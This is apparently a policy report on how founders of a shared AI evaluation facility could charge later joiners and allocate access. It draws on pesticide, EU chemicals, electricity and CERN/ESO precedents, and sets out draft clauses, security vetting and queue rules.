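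In support of a position like Stauffer's, pesticide inventors told Congress that few companies would pay for research if competitors could use the successes without helping to pay for the failures. According to the law journal article, however, Congress wanted to help small companies enter the market, and the Justice Department had warned that compensation could make the data too expensive for them. The case for royalties is even weaker for a test facility, because founders use it from the day it opens, whereas a pesticide maker sells nothing while it waits for approval. The premium described in the previous section would compensate founders for the risk that nobody joins, and would cost much less than royalties.

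A later panel based its award only on costs. Griffin had relied on 118 studies by Cheminova to sell malathion, an insecticide, and argued that it should pay less because it had a smaller share of the market. The arbitrators instead adjusted the cost of the studies for inflation and split it almost equally, reasoning that both companies had the same opportunity to sell. Griffin owed $13,264,090, according to *Cheminova A/S v. Griffin L.L.C* (2002), a ruling of the same district court. But one panel's decision does not bind the next, and Bergeson and Hutton wrote in 2005 that the lack of a standard still left considerable room for dispute. They saw much less ambiguity when the EPA demands new tests of a pesticide already on sale. In those cases, the law refers to sharing the cost of data instead of compensating someone for it, and founders of shared AI evaluation infrastructure can use the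 same wording at no expense.

The Griffin case was also slow. The arbitration lasted about 18 months, with 11 days of hearings and 16 witnesses. Griffin received its registrations in 1998 and was still resisting payment when the court confirmed the award in 2002. It argued that Cheminova's only remedy was to have the EPA cancel the registrations. The judge disagreed, partly because Griffin would by then have sold malathion for more than three years without paying for the data. A comparable delay would take up more than half of the illustrative facility's six-year life.

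### Chemicals and the duty to show receipts

REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, requires companies that make or import more than small quantities of a substance to register it. Companies that register the same substance must share certain data and divide the costs in a fair, transparent and non-discriminatory way. By 2016 the European Commission had concluded that data sharing was falling short of expectations and that small and medium-sized companies were suffering most. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/9* (2016) set out more precisely what companies had to do.

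Each data-sharing agreement must now list every item of data with its cost, justify administrative costs separately and include a reimbursement mechanism. A company pays only for data that its own registration requires. If the companies cannot agree on how to divide the costs, each pays an equal share, and earlier payers are still reimbursed when another company joins. For example, if three companies have each paid €200,000 for studies, a fourth that needs the same studies would pay €150,000, and the first three would get back €50,000 each. This is the original-cost rule from the previous section, under which D would pay $15 million.

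Under REACH, a company can rely on studies submitted at least 12 years earlier without paying for them. Participants have to record their costs and any compensation every year, keep the records for at least 12 years after the latest study, and show them free of charge to any participant that asks. Companies with agreements that predated the 2016 rules could drop the reimbursement mechanism if they all consented, but a newcomer that had not signed the waiver could insist on having one, so existing participants could not give up a right that mattered mainly to later ones.

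When a data owner and a newcomer cannot agree, the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) judges whether each side made every effort to do so, but it does not set a price. If only the newcomer did, ECHA can let it use the data, and the owner can still claim a share of the cost in a national court. A data owner therefore cannot keep a competitor out simply by negotiating slowly.

Lexgo's *ECHA publishes REACH and BPR data sharing dispute decisions* covers the first 27 published decisions, 25 of them under REACH. Common complaints were unclear cost breakdowns, unjustified yearly price increases and prices that were not adjusted for tonnage. Tonnage matters because companies that handle small quantities generally need fewer tests, so a single price makes them pay for data they do not need. A test facility would make the same mistake if it charged developers for a biology laboratory when they only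 wanted to use the cluster.

A dispute over the dye Acid Orange 7 shows that explaining a price does little good if the data owners never change it. Four Italian and Dutch companies had challenged the choice of studies, the administrative costs and the surcharges. The data owners answered their questions but did not change the proposed terms, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *BoA Issues Landmark Decision In Data Sharing Dispute*. In April 2019 ECHA's Board of Appeal rejected all of the data owners' arguments. Burges Salmon's *What is fair in the context of data and cost sharing* said the decision might encourage more companies to bring disputes. In another case, ECHA found that a data owner had "effectively blocked the negotiations", in part over a newcomer's request for a reimbursement scheme, and the owner appealed.

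These arguments have continued under the 2016 rules. ECHA's list of decisions includes five from 28 August 2023 to 9 January 2024. ECHA recorded all five as favourable to the newcomer, and three concerned delay. The list omits agreements that companies reached without a dispute, so it can't be used to measure how often the system works.

### Sharing an electricity connection

The first customer to connect at the end of a long road may have to pay for a new electricity line. Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, points out in its *Electricity (Connection Charges) Regulations* that a neighbour who later connects to the same line for much less free-rides on the first customer's investment.

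*The Electricity (Connection Charges) Regulations 2017* require the distributor, the company that runs the local network, to collect money from a second customer who uses a connection and pass it on to the customer who originally paid for it. The second customer owes a reasonable proportion of the original cost, and the distributor must consider the maximum capacity that customer needs. If a factory paid £400,000 for a line and a second customer needs a quarter of the line's capacity, the distributor might charge the second customer £100,000, deduct its administrative expenses and give the factory the rest. If several customers have already paid, each receives money in proportion to its contribution.

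The charge applies for ten years and does not have to fall as the line ages. A customer that connects a month before the deadline could pay £100,000, while one that connects a month after it would pay nothing. A fee that falls steadily to zero gives nobody a reason to wait for one particular date. At the illustrative facility, the unrecovered cost falls by about $830,000 a month, so D would save only about $420,000 by waiting two months.

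Britain's first version of this rule, in regulations from 2002, had a five-year limit and applied only when customers had paid all or most of the cost and the distributor had built the connection. A customer that paid 40%, or hired an independent builder, got nothing back. The 2017 regulations extended the limit to ten years and covered both cases.

When an independent company built the line, the distributor may not have the receipts. It then estimates the original cost as

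E × A ÷ B

where E is what the distributor would spend to build the line today, A is the retail price index when the line was built and B is the index now. If the work would cost £120,000 today and prices have risen by a third, the estimate is £90,000. This is reasonable for cables, whose prices may roughly follow inflation, but it would work badly for accelerators. If the price of computing falls 30% a year, replacing the computing power of $40 million worth of chips would cost under $20 million two years later. Founders that lost their receipts could therefore lose more than half of their claim for the chips.

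Under the regulations, a distributor need not demand a payment if it would have less than £300 left to pass on, and it need not pay any individual less than that. To be repaid, a customer that obtained the original connection generally must still own or occupy the same premises. Founders might instead prefer a rule that a company taking over a founder's place in the facility also takes over its right to repayment.

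*The Electricity (Connection Charges) (Amendment) Regulations 2022* changed the rules again for connections that customers formally request from 1 April 2023. Second customers now pay towards strengthening the wider network in fewer cases. Distributors also no longer have to collect a payment if they are not required to pass it on and do not intend to. Without such a rule, D could pay a founder's share even after the founder had declined it.

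The distributor must warn the second customer of the likely charge as soon as it reasonably can. A customer that asks for information about the original cost can wait for an answer before paying. If it takes a dispute to Ofgem, it can wait for the outcome unless someone with authority orders payment sooner. This protects a household from a large bill it does not understand, but at a test facility it would let D use the accelerators and delay payment by prolonging a dispute.

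The rules for electricity and chemicals, like the Griffin award, start from the original cost and do not require the charge to fall with age. This makes sense for a sound toxicity study, which can support a registration ten years later, and for a power line that lasts for decades, but less so for chips with a six-year life or AI tests that newer models make obsolete in months. Founders would do better to copy these regimes' records and procedures than their pricing rules.

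### What states pay to join CERN and ESO

CERN and the European Southern Observatory (ESO), which runs telescopes in Chile, charge countries for joining late. Under their founding treaties, a new member pays a special contribution towards past capital spending, on top of its yearly contribution. The existing members set the amount by a council vote. At CERN, the money normally reduces what the other members owe, which has the same effect as repaying them.

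Ireland joined ESO in 2018 for an entry fee of about €14.7 million, or about four years of its yearly contributions of around €3.5 million. If D split the running costs equally with the three founders, it would pay $2 million a year, so its $10 million fee would equal five years of contributions.

A state that thinks the entry fee is too high can negotiate or stay out, but it cannot take the council to an arbitrator. This works reasonably well because existing members usually want another country to help pay for new equipment. Three AI developers would have more mixed motives when deciding what a fourth should pay, since admitting the fourth might help a competitor release its next model sooner.

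The United Kingdom's accession to ESO shows the risks of accepting a promise in place of cash. The UK joined in 2002 and paid part of its entry fee with a new telescope, VISTA, which ESO did not formally receive until December 2009. If an in-kind payment to the illustrative facility took seven years to arrive, the original equipment would already have reached the end of its planned life.

Brazil signed an agreement to join the European Southern Observatory (ESO) in December 2010 but never completed ratification. Brazilian astronomers could still apply for telescope time on the same terms as astronomers from member states until ESO suspended the arrangement in 2018. ESO had been counting on Brazil's money for its next giant telescope. A shared evaluation facility can let a new member start work before the paperwork is finished, but it should have the member's money, or a bank's guarantee of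 it, before running the member's first test.

### When an entry fee protects members from competition

The Associated Press (AP), a news agency owned by its member newspapers, charged newcomers for a different reason, which was to protect existing members from competition. Its rules made joining hard for a newspaper that competed with a member. The US Supreme Court upheld an order against those rules in *Associated Press v. United States* (1945).

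The board of the Associated Press (AP) could admit a newspaper without an entry fee if it competed with no existing member. If the applicant competed with a member that did not waive its protection, it needed a majority vote of the members and had to pay 10% of all the regular charges AP had collected since October 1900 from members that published in the same city and the same part of the day.

AP charged the fee only to newcomers that competed with existing members, and it let a member waive the fee for its own competitor, which makes sense mainly as protection from competition. Members could fairly say they had spent decades paying for a service the newcomer would get at once, but a fee for those past costs would have applied to every newcomer. Dissenting justices pointed out that newspapers could buy news from other agencies. A developer could similarly rent accelerators elsewhere, but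 it might not find another secure site that its own security staff would accept.

AP's formula also made the fee rise over time, when it should have fallen. If the illustrative facility charged each newcomer 10% of everything the founders had spent on building and running it, the fee would grow with every year of operation.

| | Joining after year 2 | Joining after year 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' spending so far | $76 million | $92 million |
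| Fee at 10% of that spending | $7.6 million | $9.2 million |
| Fee under the unrecovered-cost rule | $10 million | $4 million |

The AP-style fee rises as the equipment wears out. A developer that joined after year 4 would pay $4.6 million for each remaining year of access, more than twice what it would pay under the unrecovered-cost rule.

The order still let AP restrict membership if its rules stated that it would not consider how an applicant might affect competition with existing members. Founders can adopt the same principle by charging every newcomer according to a published formula, whether or not it competes with them.

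### Draft clauses for an AI facility

These clauses use the illustrative facility's figures. A lawyer would have to adapt them to local law, and the details of equipment and users belong in schedules attached to the contract.

1. *Cost records.* By 31 March each year, the Facility shall give every user an itemised account of building costs, write-offs, grants, donated credits and repayments. It shall give the same account to any developer that formally applies to join. No later user owes a share of a cost that is missing from the account. The Facility shall keep its accounts until two years after the end date.

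2. *Fee schedule.* A later user shall pay the unrecovered cost, multiplied by its own reserved capacity and divided by the reserved capacity of all users, including itself. Schedule A states the unrecovered cost for each month. The Facility shall charge a developer on this basis whether or not it competes with an existing user.

3. *End date.* A developer that joins more than six years after opening owes no fee for the original equipment. Replacement equipment has its own schedule and does not extend the first one.

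4. *Cap on total recovery.* The founders together may not recover more from later users than the unrecovered cost on the day the first later user joined. They may not recover any cost that a public grant covered.

5. *Waiver.* The Facility shall reduce or waive the fee for small developers under Schedule B. A founder may decline its own repayment, in which case the Facility shall reduce the later user's fee by the same amount. An agreement among existing users to suspend any of these clauses does not bind a later user that has not signed it.

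6. *Arbitration.* A later user that disputes its fee shall pay the scheduled amount into escrow and may then use the Facility at once. If the parties have not agreed within 30 days, a single arbitrator shall decide within a further 60. The arbitrator may correct the accounts and the calculation but may not award a royalty or any payment for earlier entry to a market. The parties shall share the arbitrator's fee, pay their own lawyers and accept that a court may enforce the decision.

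The record-keeping clause could reveal business secrets. A developer's reserved capacity may show when it plans to release a model, and an itemised account may show what discount one founder gets from a chip supplier. US pesticide law offers a partial answer, as it requires companies that submit data jointly to choose one agent to handle later compensation claims. An outside accountant could do this job for the facility, checking every invoice and showing users only the total for each budget line.

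The schedule leaves less to argue about but cannot prevent every dispute. Suppose D joins after two years, when the accounts show an unrecovered cost of $40 million. D objects that this includes $3 million for a cooling system that never worked. Because the four members have equal capacities, D puts a quarter of the unrecovered cost, $10 million, in escrow (an account held by a neutral party) and starts testing. If the arbitrator agrees with D, the unrecovered cost falls to $37 million and the fee to $9.25 million. D gets $750,000 back, and each founder receives about $3.08 million instead of $3.33 million. The process takes at most 90 days, compared with 18 months in the Griffin case.

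The founders could also argue that D should help pay for the failed system, because they learned from it how to build the working one. Pesticide inventors made a similar argument about unsuccessful research. The founders should settle this in advance, and a sensible rule would include failed work only if it was in the original budget. They would then have no reason to add the cost of earlier failures after D had shown interest.

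The cap in clause 4 would be $40 million for D. The clause 2 formula could never reach that amount without a premium, and in the earlier example the founders recover only $13 million from D and E together. The cap is there in case the founders add a large premium or an arbitrator departs from the schedule. It would rule out any charge close to the $96 million royalty.

Some newcomers may ask for a tighter limit. In the 1970s, a trade association of smaller pesticide companies proposed basing compensation on one and a half times the original cost of the data or the cost of reproducing them, whichever was less. Limiting the charge for the facility's accelerators to their replacement cost would help D when chip prices fell. After two years, $26.7 million of the accelerators' cost would be unrecovered, but with prices falling 30% a year, replacing them would cost only $19.6 million. D's fee would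 drop by about $1.8 million. If chip prices had risen, D would still pay the ordinary fee. The founders would lose money whenever prices fell and gain nothing when they rose, so they should agree to this limit only if D would otherwise build or rent elsewhere.

The wording on lawyers in clause 6 comes from a dispute between two pesticide companies, Drexel and Albaugh, whose contract let Drexel recover certain data compensation costs. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that the general word "costs" did not cover lawyers' fees or the expense of arbitration, according to Taft's *Sixth Circuit Limits Contractual Recovery of FIFRA "Data Compensation" Costs*. The court also excluded costs that Drexel incurred during the contract but paid after it ended. The ruling applied Tennessee law, but any facility's contract should define which costs it covers and whether coverage depends on the date of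 the work or the date of payment.

The facility should not copy the harshest penalty in US pesticide law, under which the EPA cancels a company's registration for not paying and the company can no longer sell the pesticide. If a test site shut out a developer that had not paid, the developer might release its model with less testing, and the public would bear part of the risk. Escrow and a court-enforceable decision make this penalty mostly unnecessary. The law's penalty for data owners is safer to borrow. A founder that refused to take part in arbitration could lose its share of the disputed fee, which would go back to the newcomer.

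The clauses also lack the legal backing that most of the older regimes have. Pesticide companies can use one another's data because a statute allows it, and British distributors generally have to connect customers who ask. No comparable law requires the founders to admit D. A fair fee is of little use to a developer that the founders can refuse, so the contract also has to specify who may join.

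## Deciding who gets access and in what order

The founders' contract has to specify who may apply, what security checks applicants must pass, how much capacity each group of users gets, who goes first when the cluster is full, and what applicants can do if they are refused. Public supercomputing centers already have rules for most of these matters, but their machines were not designed to hold a competitor's unreleased model.

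Suppose the illustrative facility receives four requests on the same morning, in the order shown. Every figure is an assumption.

| Request | Accelerators | Days | Accelerator-hours | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic project on test methods | 400 | 10 | 96,000 | None |
| Small developer's first test | 50 | 4 | 4,800 | Release in six weeks |
| Frontier developer's pre-release test | 840 | 10 | 201,600 | Release in ten days |
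| Investigation of an incident | 150 | 6 | 21,600 | As soon as possible |

The pre-release test is the earlier one that took 600 accelerators for two weeks, now compressed into ten days. The academic project can pause or run on fewer accelerators, but the other three need their full number throughout. Together they need 324,000 accelerator-hours, but the cluster can supply only 240,000 in ten days.

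### Who may apply

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, lends a computing cluster to outside researchers, but only for machine-learning safety projects that its staff have approved in advance. It excludes work that makes models safer only by making them more capable in general, and it suspends anyone who uses the cluster for other purposes.

That line is harder to draw at a test facility, because testing for a dangerous ability means measuring a capability, and a developer could use the results to train a better model. The facility cannot check why a developer wants a result, but it can use job records to check whether someone trained a model. A workable rule would therefore allow tests and ban training, except for the small amount of extra training (fine-tuning) that evaluators use to find out what a model can do.

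Other public schemes select users by the type of institution they belong to and where it is. *Compute for Good* (Bas and Acelas, 2024) puts the cost of the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) at about $2.6 billion from 2024 to 2030. The National Science Foundation launched the NAIRR pilot in January 2024. The pilot takes proposals from researchers and teachers at American institutions, including non-profits and government agencies, and from small companies that hold federal grants. An American non-profit evaluator could apply to investigate an incident, but a small developer without a federal grant could not apply to test its model.

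A test facility should admit small developers, since their models may be as dangerous to the public as anyone else's. It also needs a rule for foreign users before the first one applies. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) covers very large AI computing sites called gigafactories. It requires a body representing the public funders to approve in advance any access agreement with a non-EU organisation that might raise security concerns. The founders of a test facility could give the host government a similar veto, but they should not have one themselves, because they could use it to exclude competitors.

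### Security checks and levels of access

How much checking an applicant needs depends on how much of the model its staff will see. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three access levels and matches them to the standards in the EU's code of practice. The last column of the table applies the levels to a shared site.

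| Level | What the evaluator can do | Main security worry | What a shared site needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Send prompts and read the answers | Someone copies the model's behaviour through mass querying | An ordinary cluster, because the model stays with its developer |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Also see some internal signals and fine-tune the model | Someone works out the model's design or leaks ways round its safeguards | Separate accounts and storage for each developer, and records of every session |
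| AL3, "white-box" | See and change everything, including the weights | Someone steals or alters the model | Machines that serve one developer at a time |

Charnock and colleagues judge that AL3 gives the most accurate results. They also note that a developer can provide some of this access through a controlled interface or at its own offices while keeping the weights on its servers. A shared site therefore has to offer developers something their own offices do not, such as a test suite that its creators will not show them.

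Deeper access raises some risks more than others. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, rate each type of access against a list of security risks and find the highest overall risk where evaluators can change a model's internals. Access to the computers that run the model carries a high risk of stolen passwords and of users keeping access after their work ends, and they describe it as the hardest type to detect and revoke. Administrators at a shared site have this access for every developer's model, so the facility should vet them first and most thoroughly.

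These ratings came from workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and Hurel and colleagues call them only indicative. Google supported the project, and developers have an interest in how outsiders perceive the risks of access. However, the paper argues for controlled access instead of blanket restrictions. The paper does not cover government evaluators, so AISI and CAISI would need separate terms.

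Vetting people is not enough if they can take copies of the model away. Hurel and colleagues note that in 2023 Meta gave approved researchers its LLaMA model without restricting access to the files, and someone published the whole model, including its weights, on a file-sharing network. They propose controls including environments that block file exports, passwords that expire automatically, and a security assessment of each evaluator before access begins.

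AL3 tests limit sharing the most. Suppose the facility needs three days to wipe and inspect a group of machines after each developer leaves. A four-day test then occupies the machines for seven days, and wiping and inspection take up 43% of that time. For a 20-day test, they take up 13%. The facility should therefore schedule each developer's AL3 tests back to back and offer small developers AL1 or AL2 access where that would answer the question.

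Vetting also has to happen before anyone needs the machines. If it takes four weeks, investigators who apply on the day of an incident will start a month late. A standing list of vetted evaluators would solve this, provided the facility renews each clearance every year and checks new staff as they join. The facility could also accept parts of other bodies' checks, such as California's review of auditors' cybersecurity.

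Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who work for several developers may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. A shared site's own testers might see four companies' unreleased models in a year. The facility could assign different testers to close competitors, but with only 15 operating staff it could not do this for every test.

### Dividing capacity between groups of users

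The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), through which the EU and its partner countries jointly buy supercomputers, divides machine time according to how much each party paid. Under its 2021 regulation, the EU's share of the time on each of the largest machines is proportional to its share of the total cost of ownership, up to 50%. The limit is 35% on mid-range machines. The host country, or the group of countries that helped fund the machine, gets the rest.

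The gigafactory rules also make access proportional to contributions, but they count only capital spending on the computing infrastructure. At the illustrative facility, a government that paid $20 million of the $60 million building cost and none of the $48 million running cost would get 33% of the hours if the contract counted only building costs, and about 19% if it counted both. The difference is about 1.3 million accelerator-hours a year. Counting both costs is fairer when some founders help to run the site and others do not.

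EuroHPC then allots up to 30% of the EU's share to companies' AI projects, free of charge for small and medium-sized firms, according to slides from EuroHPC JU (2025). On a machine where the EU holds half the time, these projects can get at most 15% of the total. The 2021 regulation also limits commercial users, who pay market prices, to 20% of the EU's time. EuroHPC's governing board can move time between groups, and the gigafactory rules require that any significant imbalance between groups' access and their demand be corrected. A test facility also needs the power to move time between groups, because nobody can predict in 2026 how many small developers will want tests in 2029.

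Government evaluators could ask for a guaranteed place. In November 2023 the British government promised AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, priority access to the UK AI Research Resource, a group of public supercomputers with £300 million of initial investment. The announcement did not specify a number of hours or a maximum wait. A founder that wants priority for a government institute should write both into the contract, because otherwise the operator has to guess how many other users to displace.

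Bas and Acelas proposed a discretionary allowance of public computing for the European AI Office, to support research and the evaluation of frontier systems. A similar allowance would suit incident investigations, which nobody can schedule in advance. The investigation in the example needs 21,600 accelerator-hours, so 2% of the facility's yearly hours would cover eight such investigations a year. The allowance should be in hours that investigators can claim at short notice rather than in reserved machines, because 2% of the machines is only 20 accelerators and the investigation needs 150.

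#### What EU state-aid law lets founders keep

If an EU government subsidises the building, state-aid law may limit the access founders can reserve. The General Block Exemption Regulation lets governments subsidise certain projects without first asking the European Commission. Article 26 covers research infrastructure, and Article 26a, which the Commission added in 2023, covers testing and experimentation infrastructure that mostly serves companies. A site that mainly tests developers' models would probably fall under Article 26a.

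Both articles require the site to be open to several users on transparent and non-discriminatory terms. A company that financed at least 10% of the investment cost may get preferential access on better terms, provided the access is proportional to its contribution and the terms are public. At the illustrative facility, the threshold is $6 million. Article 26a normally limits the subsidy to 25% of the cost, or $15 million. Three founders that split the other $45 million equally would each pay 25% of the cost and could each get preferential access in proportion.

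The rule fits priority access better than exclusive reservation, because founders that kept others off idle machines would struggle to show that the site was open. A lawyer would have to decide whether a later user such as Developer D has "financed" the infrastructure, because D pays its $10 million buy-in fee, equal to 17% of the building cost, to the founders after construction. E's $4 million is below the threshold either way. If the money repaid to the founders is deducted from their contributions, each founder's contribution in the original example falls from 33% to 28% of the cost when D joins, and its preferential access should arguably fall too.

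The regulation was due to expire at the end of 2026, so the founders of a new site will need to check what replaces it. The regulation does not apply to a facility that receives no state aid, but a competition authority might still object if the founders used reservations to keep out rivals.

### Who goes first

The table applies five rules to the four requests. In this example, the release developer is one of three equal founders, and the other applicants have paid nothing towards the building. For the price rule, the assumed order of bids, from highest to lowest, is the release developer, the small developer, the investigators and the academics.

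| Rule | Academic project | Small developer | Pre-release test | Incident investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | Starts at once | Starts at once | Starts after 10 days, too late | Starts after 10 days |
| Peer review taking a month | Starts after a month | Starts after a month | Too late | Starts after a month |
| Highest price | Finishes on day 19 | Starts at once | Starts at once | Starts after 4 days |
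| Shares by contribution | No access | No access | Gets 333 of 840 accelerators | No access |
| Urgency and risk | Finishes on day 19 | Starts after 6 days | Starts at once | Starts at once |

#### First come, first served

This rule is easy to run and hard to manipulate, but it lets a project with no deadline delay a release test that has one. Investigators also have to wait behind the release test, even though 550 accelerators are idle at first. Most cluster software can avoid that wait by letting a smaller job go first if it delays no job ahead of it, so the investigation could start at once.

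EuroHPC uses this rule for small and medium requests, where one user's job rarely blocks another's. EuroHPC JU says it checks eligibility and technical needs within two working days for its Playground route, which is for newcomers. Its *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* offers small firms and start-ups up to 50,000 hours on its accelerators over at most three months, with approval within four working days. The small developer's 4,800 hours would be well within that 50,000-hour limit.

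#### Peer review

Peer review suits the academic project, because experts can judge whether the research is worth 96,000 accelerator-hours. That is 24,000 node-hours on a machine with four accelerators per node, which is within the 20,000 to 90,000 listed for the AI science route in slides from EuroHPC JU (2025). Review takes a month after the cut-off date, though separate EuroHPC JU slides list six months for the largest projects.

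Cut-off dates add to the wait. For benchmark runs, which measure how well software performs on a machine, EuroHPC JU (2026) promises application results and access two weeks after a monthly cut-off. An applicant that missed the cut-off by a day could wait about six weeks for a small allocation.

The release test would need EuroHPC's Large Scale route, which is for AI projects that use more than 50,000 hours, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls*. EuroHPC JU evaluates proposals for this route after each of two monthly cut-offs, so the developer could spend its ten days waiting for the next cut-off. Peer reviewers would also learn about an unreleased model, so a test facility should use peer review only for research projects.

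#### Price

An auction gives machines to the users who will pay most, and the bids show which tests developers value most. But investigators working for the public cannot easily match the bids of a company that expects to earn millions from an earlier release. In the example, they wait four days because the small developer outbids them for 50 accelerators. A public fund could bid on their behalf, but it would have to compete with some of the richest companies in the world whenever the cluster was busy.

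Price works better for choosing between developers' routine tests. A facility could charge more in busy weeks, as suggested in the earlier discussion of peak demand, and keep investigations and a share of research time out of the auction.

#### Shares by contribution

Each founder has paid for a third of the machines, but the release test needs 840 of them for ten days. If the facility divides the machines permanently, each founder gets 333, which can do only 40% of the test in that time. The other founders' machines may be idle while the test runs.

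Dividing hours over a year works much better. The release developer could borrow 121,600 accelerator-hours from the other founders and repay them later with about 4% of its own yearly share. Investigators, academics and small developers would still get no hours unless the founders set some aside for them. Contribution can reasonably determine each founder's yearly share, but it is a poor way to decide who runs on a given day.

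#### Urgency and risk

Ranking by urgency and risk gives the best result in the example. The release test and the investigation together use 990 accelerators and start immediately. The small developer starts when the investigation ends and finishes on day 10, well before its deadline. The academics use the leftover machines and finish about nine days later than they would have alone.

The rule has a serious weakness. Developers choose their own release dates, so if late requests always go to the front, developers have less reason to book early or allow enough time. Charnock and colleagues report that the EU code of practice considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, though evaluators often get much less. Ten calendar days contain at most eight business days, so even with immediate access, the release test would fall far short of that standard.

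The facility could give full priority only to developers that book at least 20 business days of testing before release. A developer that comes later could postpone its release or pay a surcharge. A 50% surcharge on the release test, at the average cost of $3.42 an hour, would raise about $345,000. That would pay for 100,800 accelerator-hours, slightly more than the academic project that the test displaces. Refusing the test would be worse for the public if the developer then released the model anyway.

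Late developers can also save time by allowing deeper access. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators need fewer samples for a statistically significant result when they can see the probabilities a model gives to possible next words. If this halved the computing needed for the release test, 420 accelerators would be enough, and the academics could start on at least 380 others immediately.

Risk is harder to rank than urgency. The facility could look at a model's training compute, the developer's own early results and whether earlier models came close to a dangerous threshold. A developer might exaggerate the danger to get a better place in the queue. It would have less reason to do so if the evaluator's final report included the claims the developer made when booking.

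Large urgent jobs could also keep small ones waiting indefinitely. The CAIS cluster's software gives lower priority to jobs that need many accelerators, though CAIS staff can raise a job's priority case by case. A test facility needs to run large jobs, so it would do better to guarantee every eligible applicant a start within, say, 30 days. The small developer's test would use only 2% of the cluster's capacity over ten days, so this guarantee would have little effect on other users.

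EuroHPC has a separate route for emergencies. When the EU asks, EuroHPC's executive director must grant direct access for crises and for work that the EU considers essential to its security. The test facility's manager could have to do the same for investigators, with a limit on hours so that nobody could keep using the emergency route for routine evaluations.

Whichever rule they choose, founders should not see the queue, because bookings, like reserved capacity, can reveal release dates. The operator can show users which dates are free without showing who has booked the others.

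### Refusals and appeals

Existing clusters offer little help to an applicant who has a deadline and a complaint about access. Under the 2021 regulation, a person who objects to a EuroHPC decision can complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration but cannot overturn the decision. CAIS tells users to contact its staff if their job is not reaching the front of the queue. This is much faster, but the staff who handle the complaint also run the queue.

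A test facility needs one appeal procedure for queue position and another for eligibility. An applicant that objects to its place in the queue needs a decision within one working day from a reviewer who does not work for any founder or user. The reviewer would only need to check whether the operator applied the published rule to the right facts. Appeals over eligibility could take ten working days, because they affect whether a developer can use the site at all.

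Refusals on security grounds are more difficult because the evidence may come from an intelligence agency or another developer. The applicant might learn only that the facility considers one of the applicant's staff a risk. A reviewer with the necessary clearance could see the evidence, and the applicant could replace the staff member without waiting for the result of the review.

The facility should not leave machines idle during an appeal, because holding 840 accelerators for a day would waste about $41,000 at the full-use cost of $2.05 per accelerator-hour. Instead, it could keep to the existing schedule and give anyone who wins an appeal the next suitable slot, with a refund if the delay made the test useless. It should also publish how many appeals founders and other users win each year. If other users win far more often than founders, the operator has probably been favouring founders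 in its first decisions.

### The cost of idle reserved capacity

If the founders reserve 40% of the facility's hours but use only half of them, and nobody else may use the rest, a fifth of the facility's capacity sits idle. At a yearly cost of $18 million, this wastes $3.6 million a year, or $21.6 million over six years, which exceeds one founder's original payment.

This figure is an average. An unused reservation does no harm when nobody else wants the hours, but in a busy fortnight it can do much more harm than the average. If the release developer were not a founder, a 40% reservation would leave it at most 600 accelerators, and it could finish only 71% of its test in ten days while reserved machines stood idle.

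Founders can reduce the waste by releasing slots they do not need. The contract could require them to confirm each booking two weeks ahead and let the operator offer every unconfirmed hour to others. If founders release 75% of their unused hours in time and other users take 80% of those, 60% of the unused hours will be used. The operator could offer the remaining hours for interruptible jobs, which stop when a founder wants its machines back. The last row of the table shows the result if these jobs fill half of the remaining hours.

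| Rule for unused reserved hours | Idle reserved hours a year | Wasted yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else may use them | 1.75 million | $3.6 million |
| Founders release them two weeks ahead | 0.70 million | $1.44 million |
| Release, plus interruptible jobs | 0.35 million | $0.72 million |

Interrupting a job can cost far less than leaving machines idle. If a job saves its progress every four hours, stopping it loses two hours of work on average. On 200 accelerators, that is 400 accelerator-hours, worth about $820 at full-use cost, while leaving the same machines idle for a week would waste about $69,000. The academic project could run with interruptions, but the investigation could not, because its work is urgent and some tests of AI agents on simulated networks would have to start again from the beginning.

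A time limit on jobs can help founders get back machines that others have borrowed. CAIS stops every job after 48 hours unless its staff have approved a longer one. Under the same rule, a founder that gave two days' notice would get its machines back without anyone losing work.

Secure rooms are much harder to lend. If wiping takes three days before a borrower arrives and three more after it leaves, a one-week gap in a founder's schedule allows only one day of testing. Founders should therefore book secure rooms only for tests that need access to the weights, and use the general cluster for the rest.

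A founder might confirm slots it does not need, to keep competitors out or in case its plans change. The gigafactory rules deal with reserved public time partly by requiring the host to submit a yearly audit report and data on how users spent the EU's hours. The test facility could go further and charge founders for every hour they confirm, whether or not they use it. At $2.05 an hour, holding 200 unneeded accelerators for a week would cost a founder $69,000. A large developer might still pay that to delay a rival's release, so the operator should also be able to reassign machines that have been idle for a day.

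## How long founders may keep capacity to themselves

Charging founders for every hour they confirm makes hoarding expensive but still allows it. Founders may also ask for exclusive reservation, which keeps others off even idle machines. They could argue that they plan to use the capacity later, have secrets to protect, may need machines urgently for safety work, or have to recover their investment. Priority access meets most of these needs while restricting everyone else much less.

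### Reasons for keeping others out

Planned use is the weakest of the four reasons. Suppose founder A expects its testing to grow and wants 200 accelerators kept free for two years. Leaving them idle would waste about $7.2 million at the full-use cost of $2.05 an hour. Under priority access, other users could run jobs on them until A gave notice. A written end date for each loan would deal with any worry A might have that a borrower would come to depend on the machines and fight to keep them.

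A developer with secrets to protect needs machines to itself only for the length of one test, from when its model weights are loaded until staff have wiped the machines. A cautious security team might still refuse any machine that a rival has ever used, because tampering with firmware (the software built into the hardware) can survive an ordinary wipe. A founder with that worry could have its own machines inside the facility, but it should pay their full cost, about $1.8 million a year for 100 accelerators.

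Urgent safety work is a better reason to keep some capacity idle. If a founder discovers that a model already on sale can help people attack a power grid, it needs machines that day. On the general cluster, the operator can free them at once by stopping interruptible jobs. A secure room can take three days to wipe, so it makes sense to keep a small one clean and empty. Holding fifty accelerators ready all year would cost about $900,000. The room should be open to whoever has the emergency, since a later user's model can be as dangerous as a founder's.

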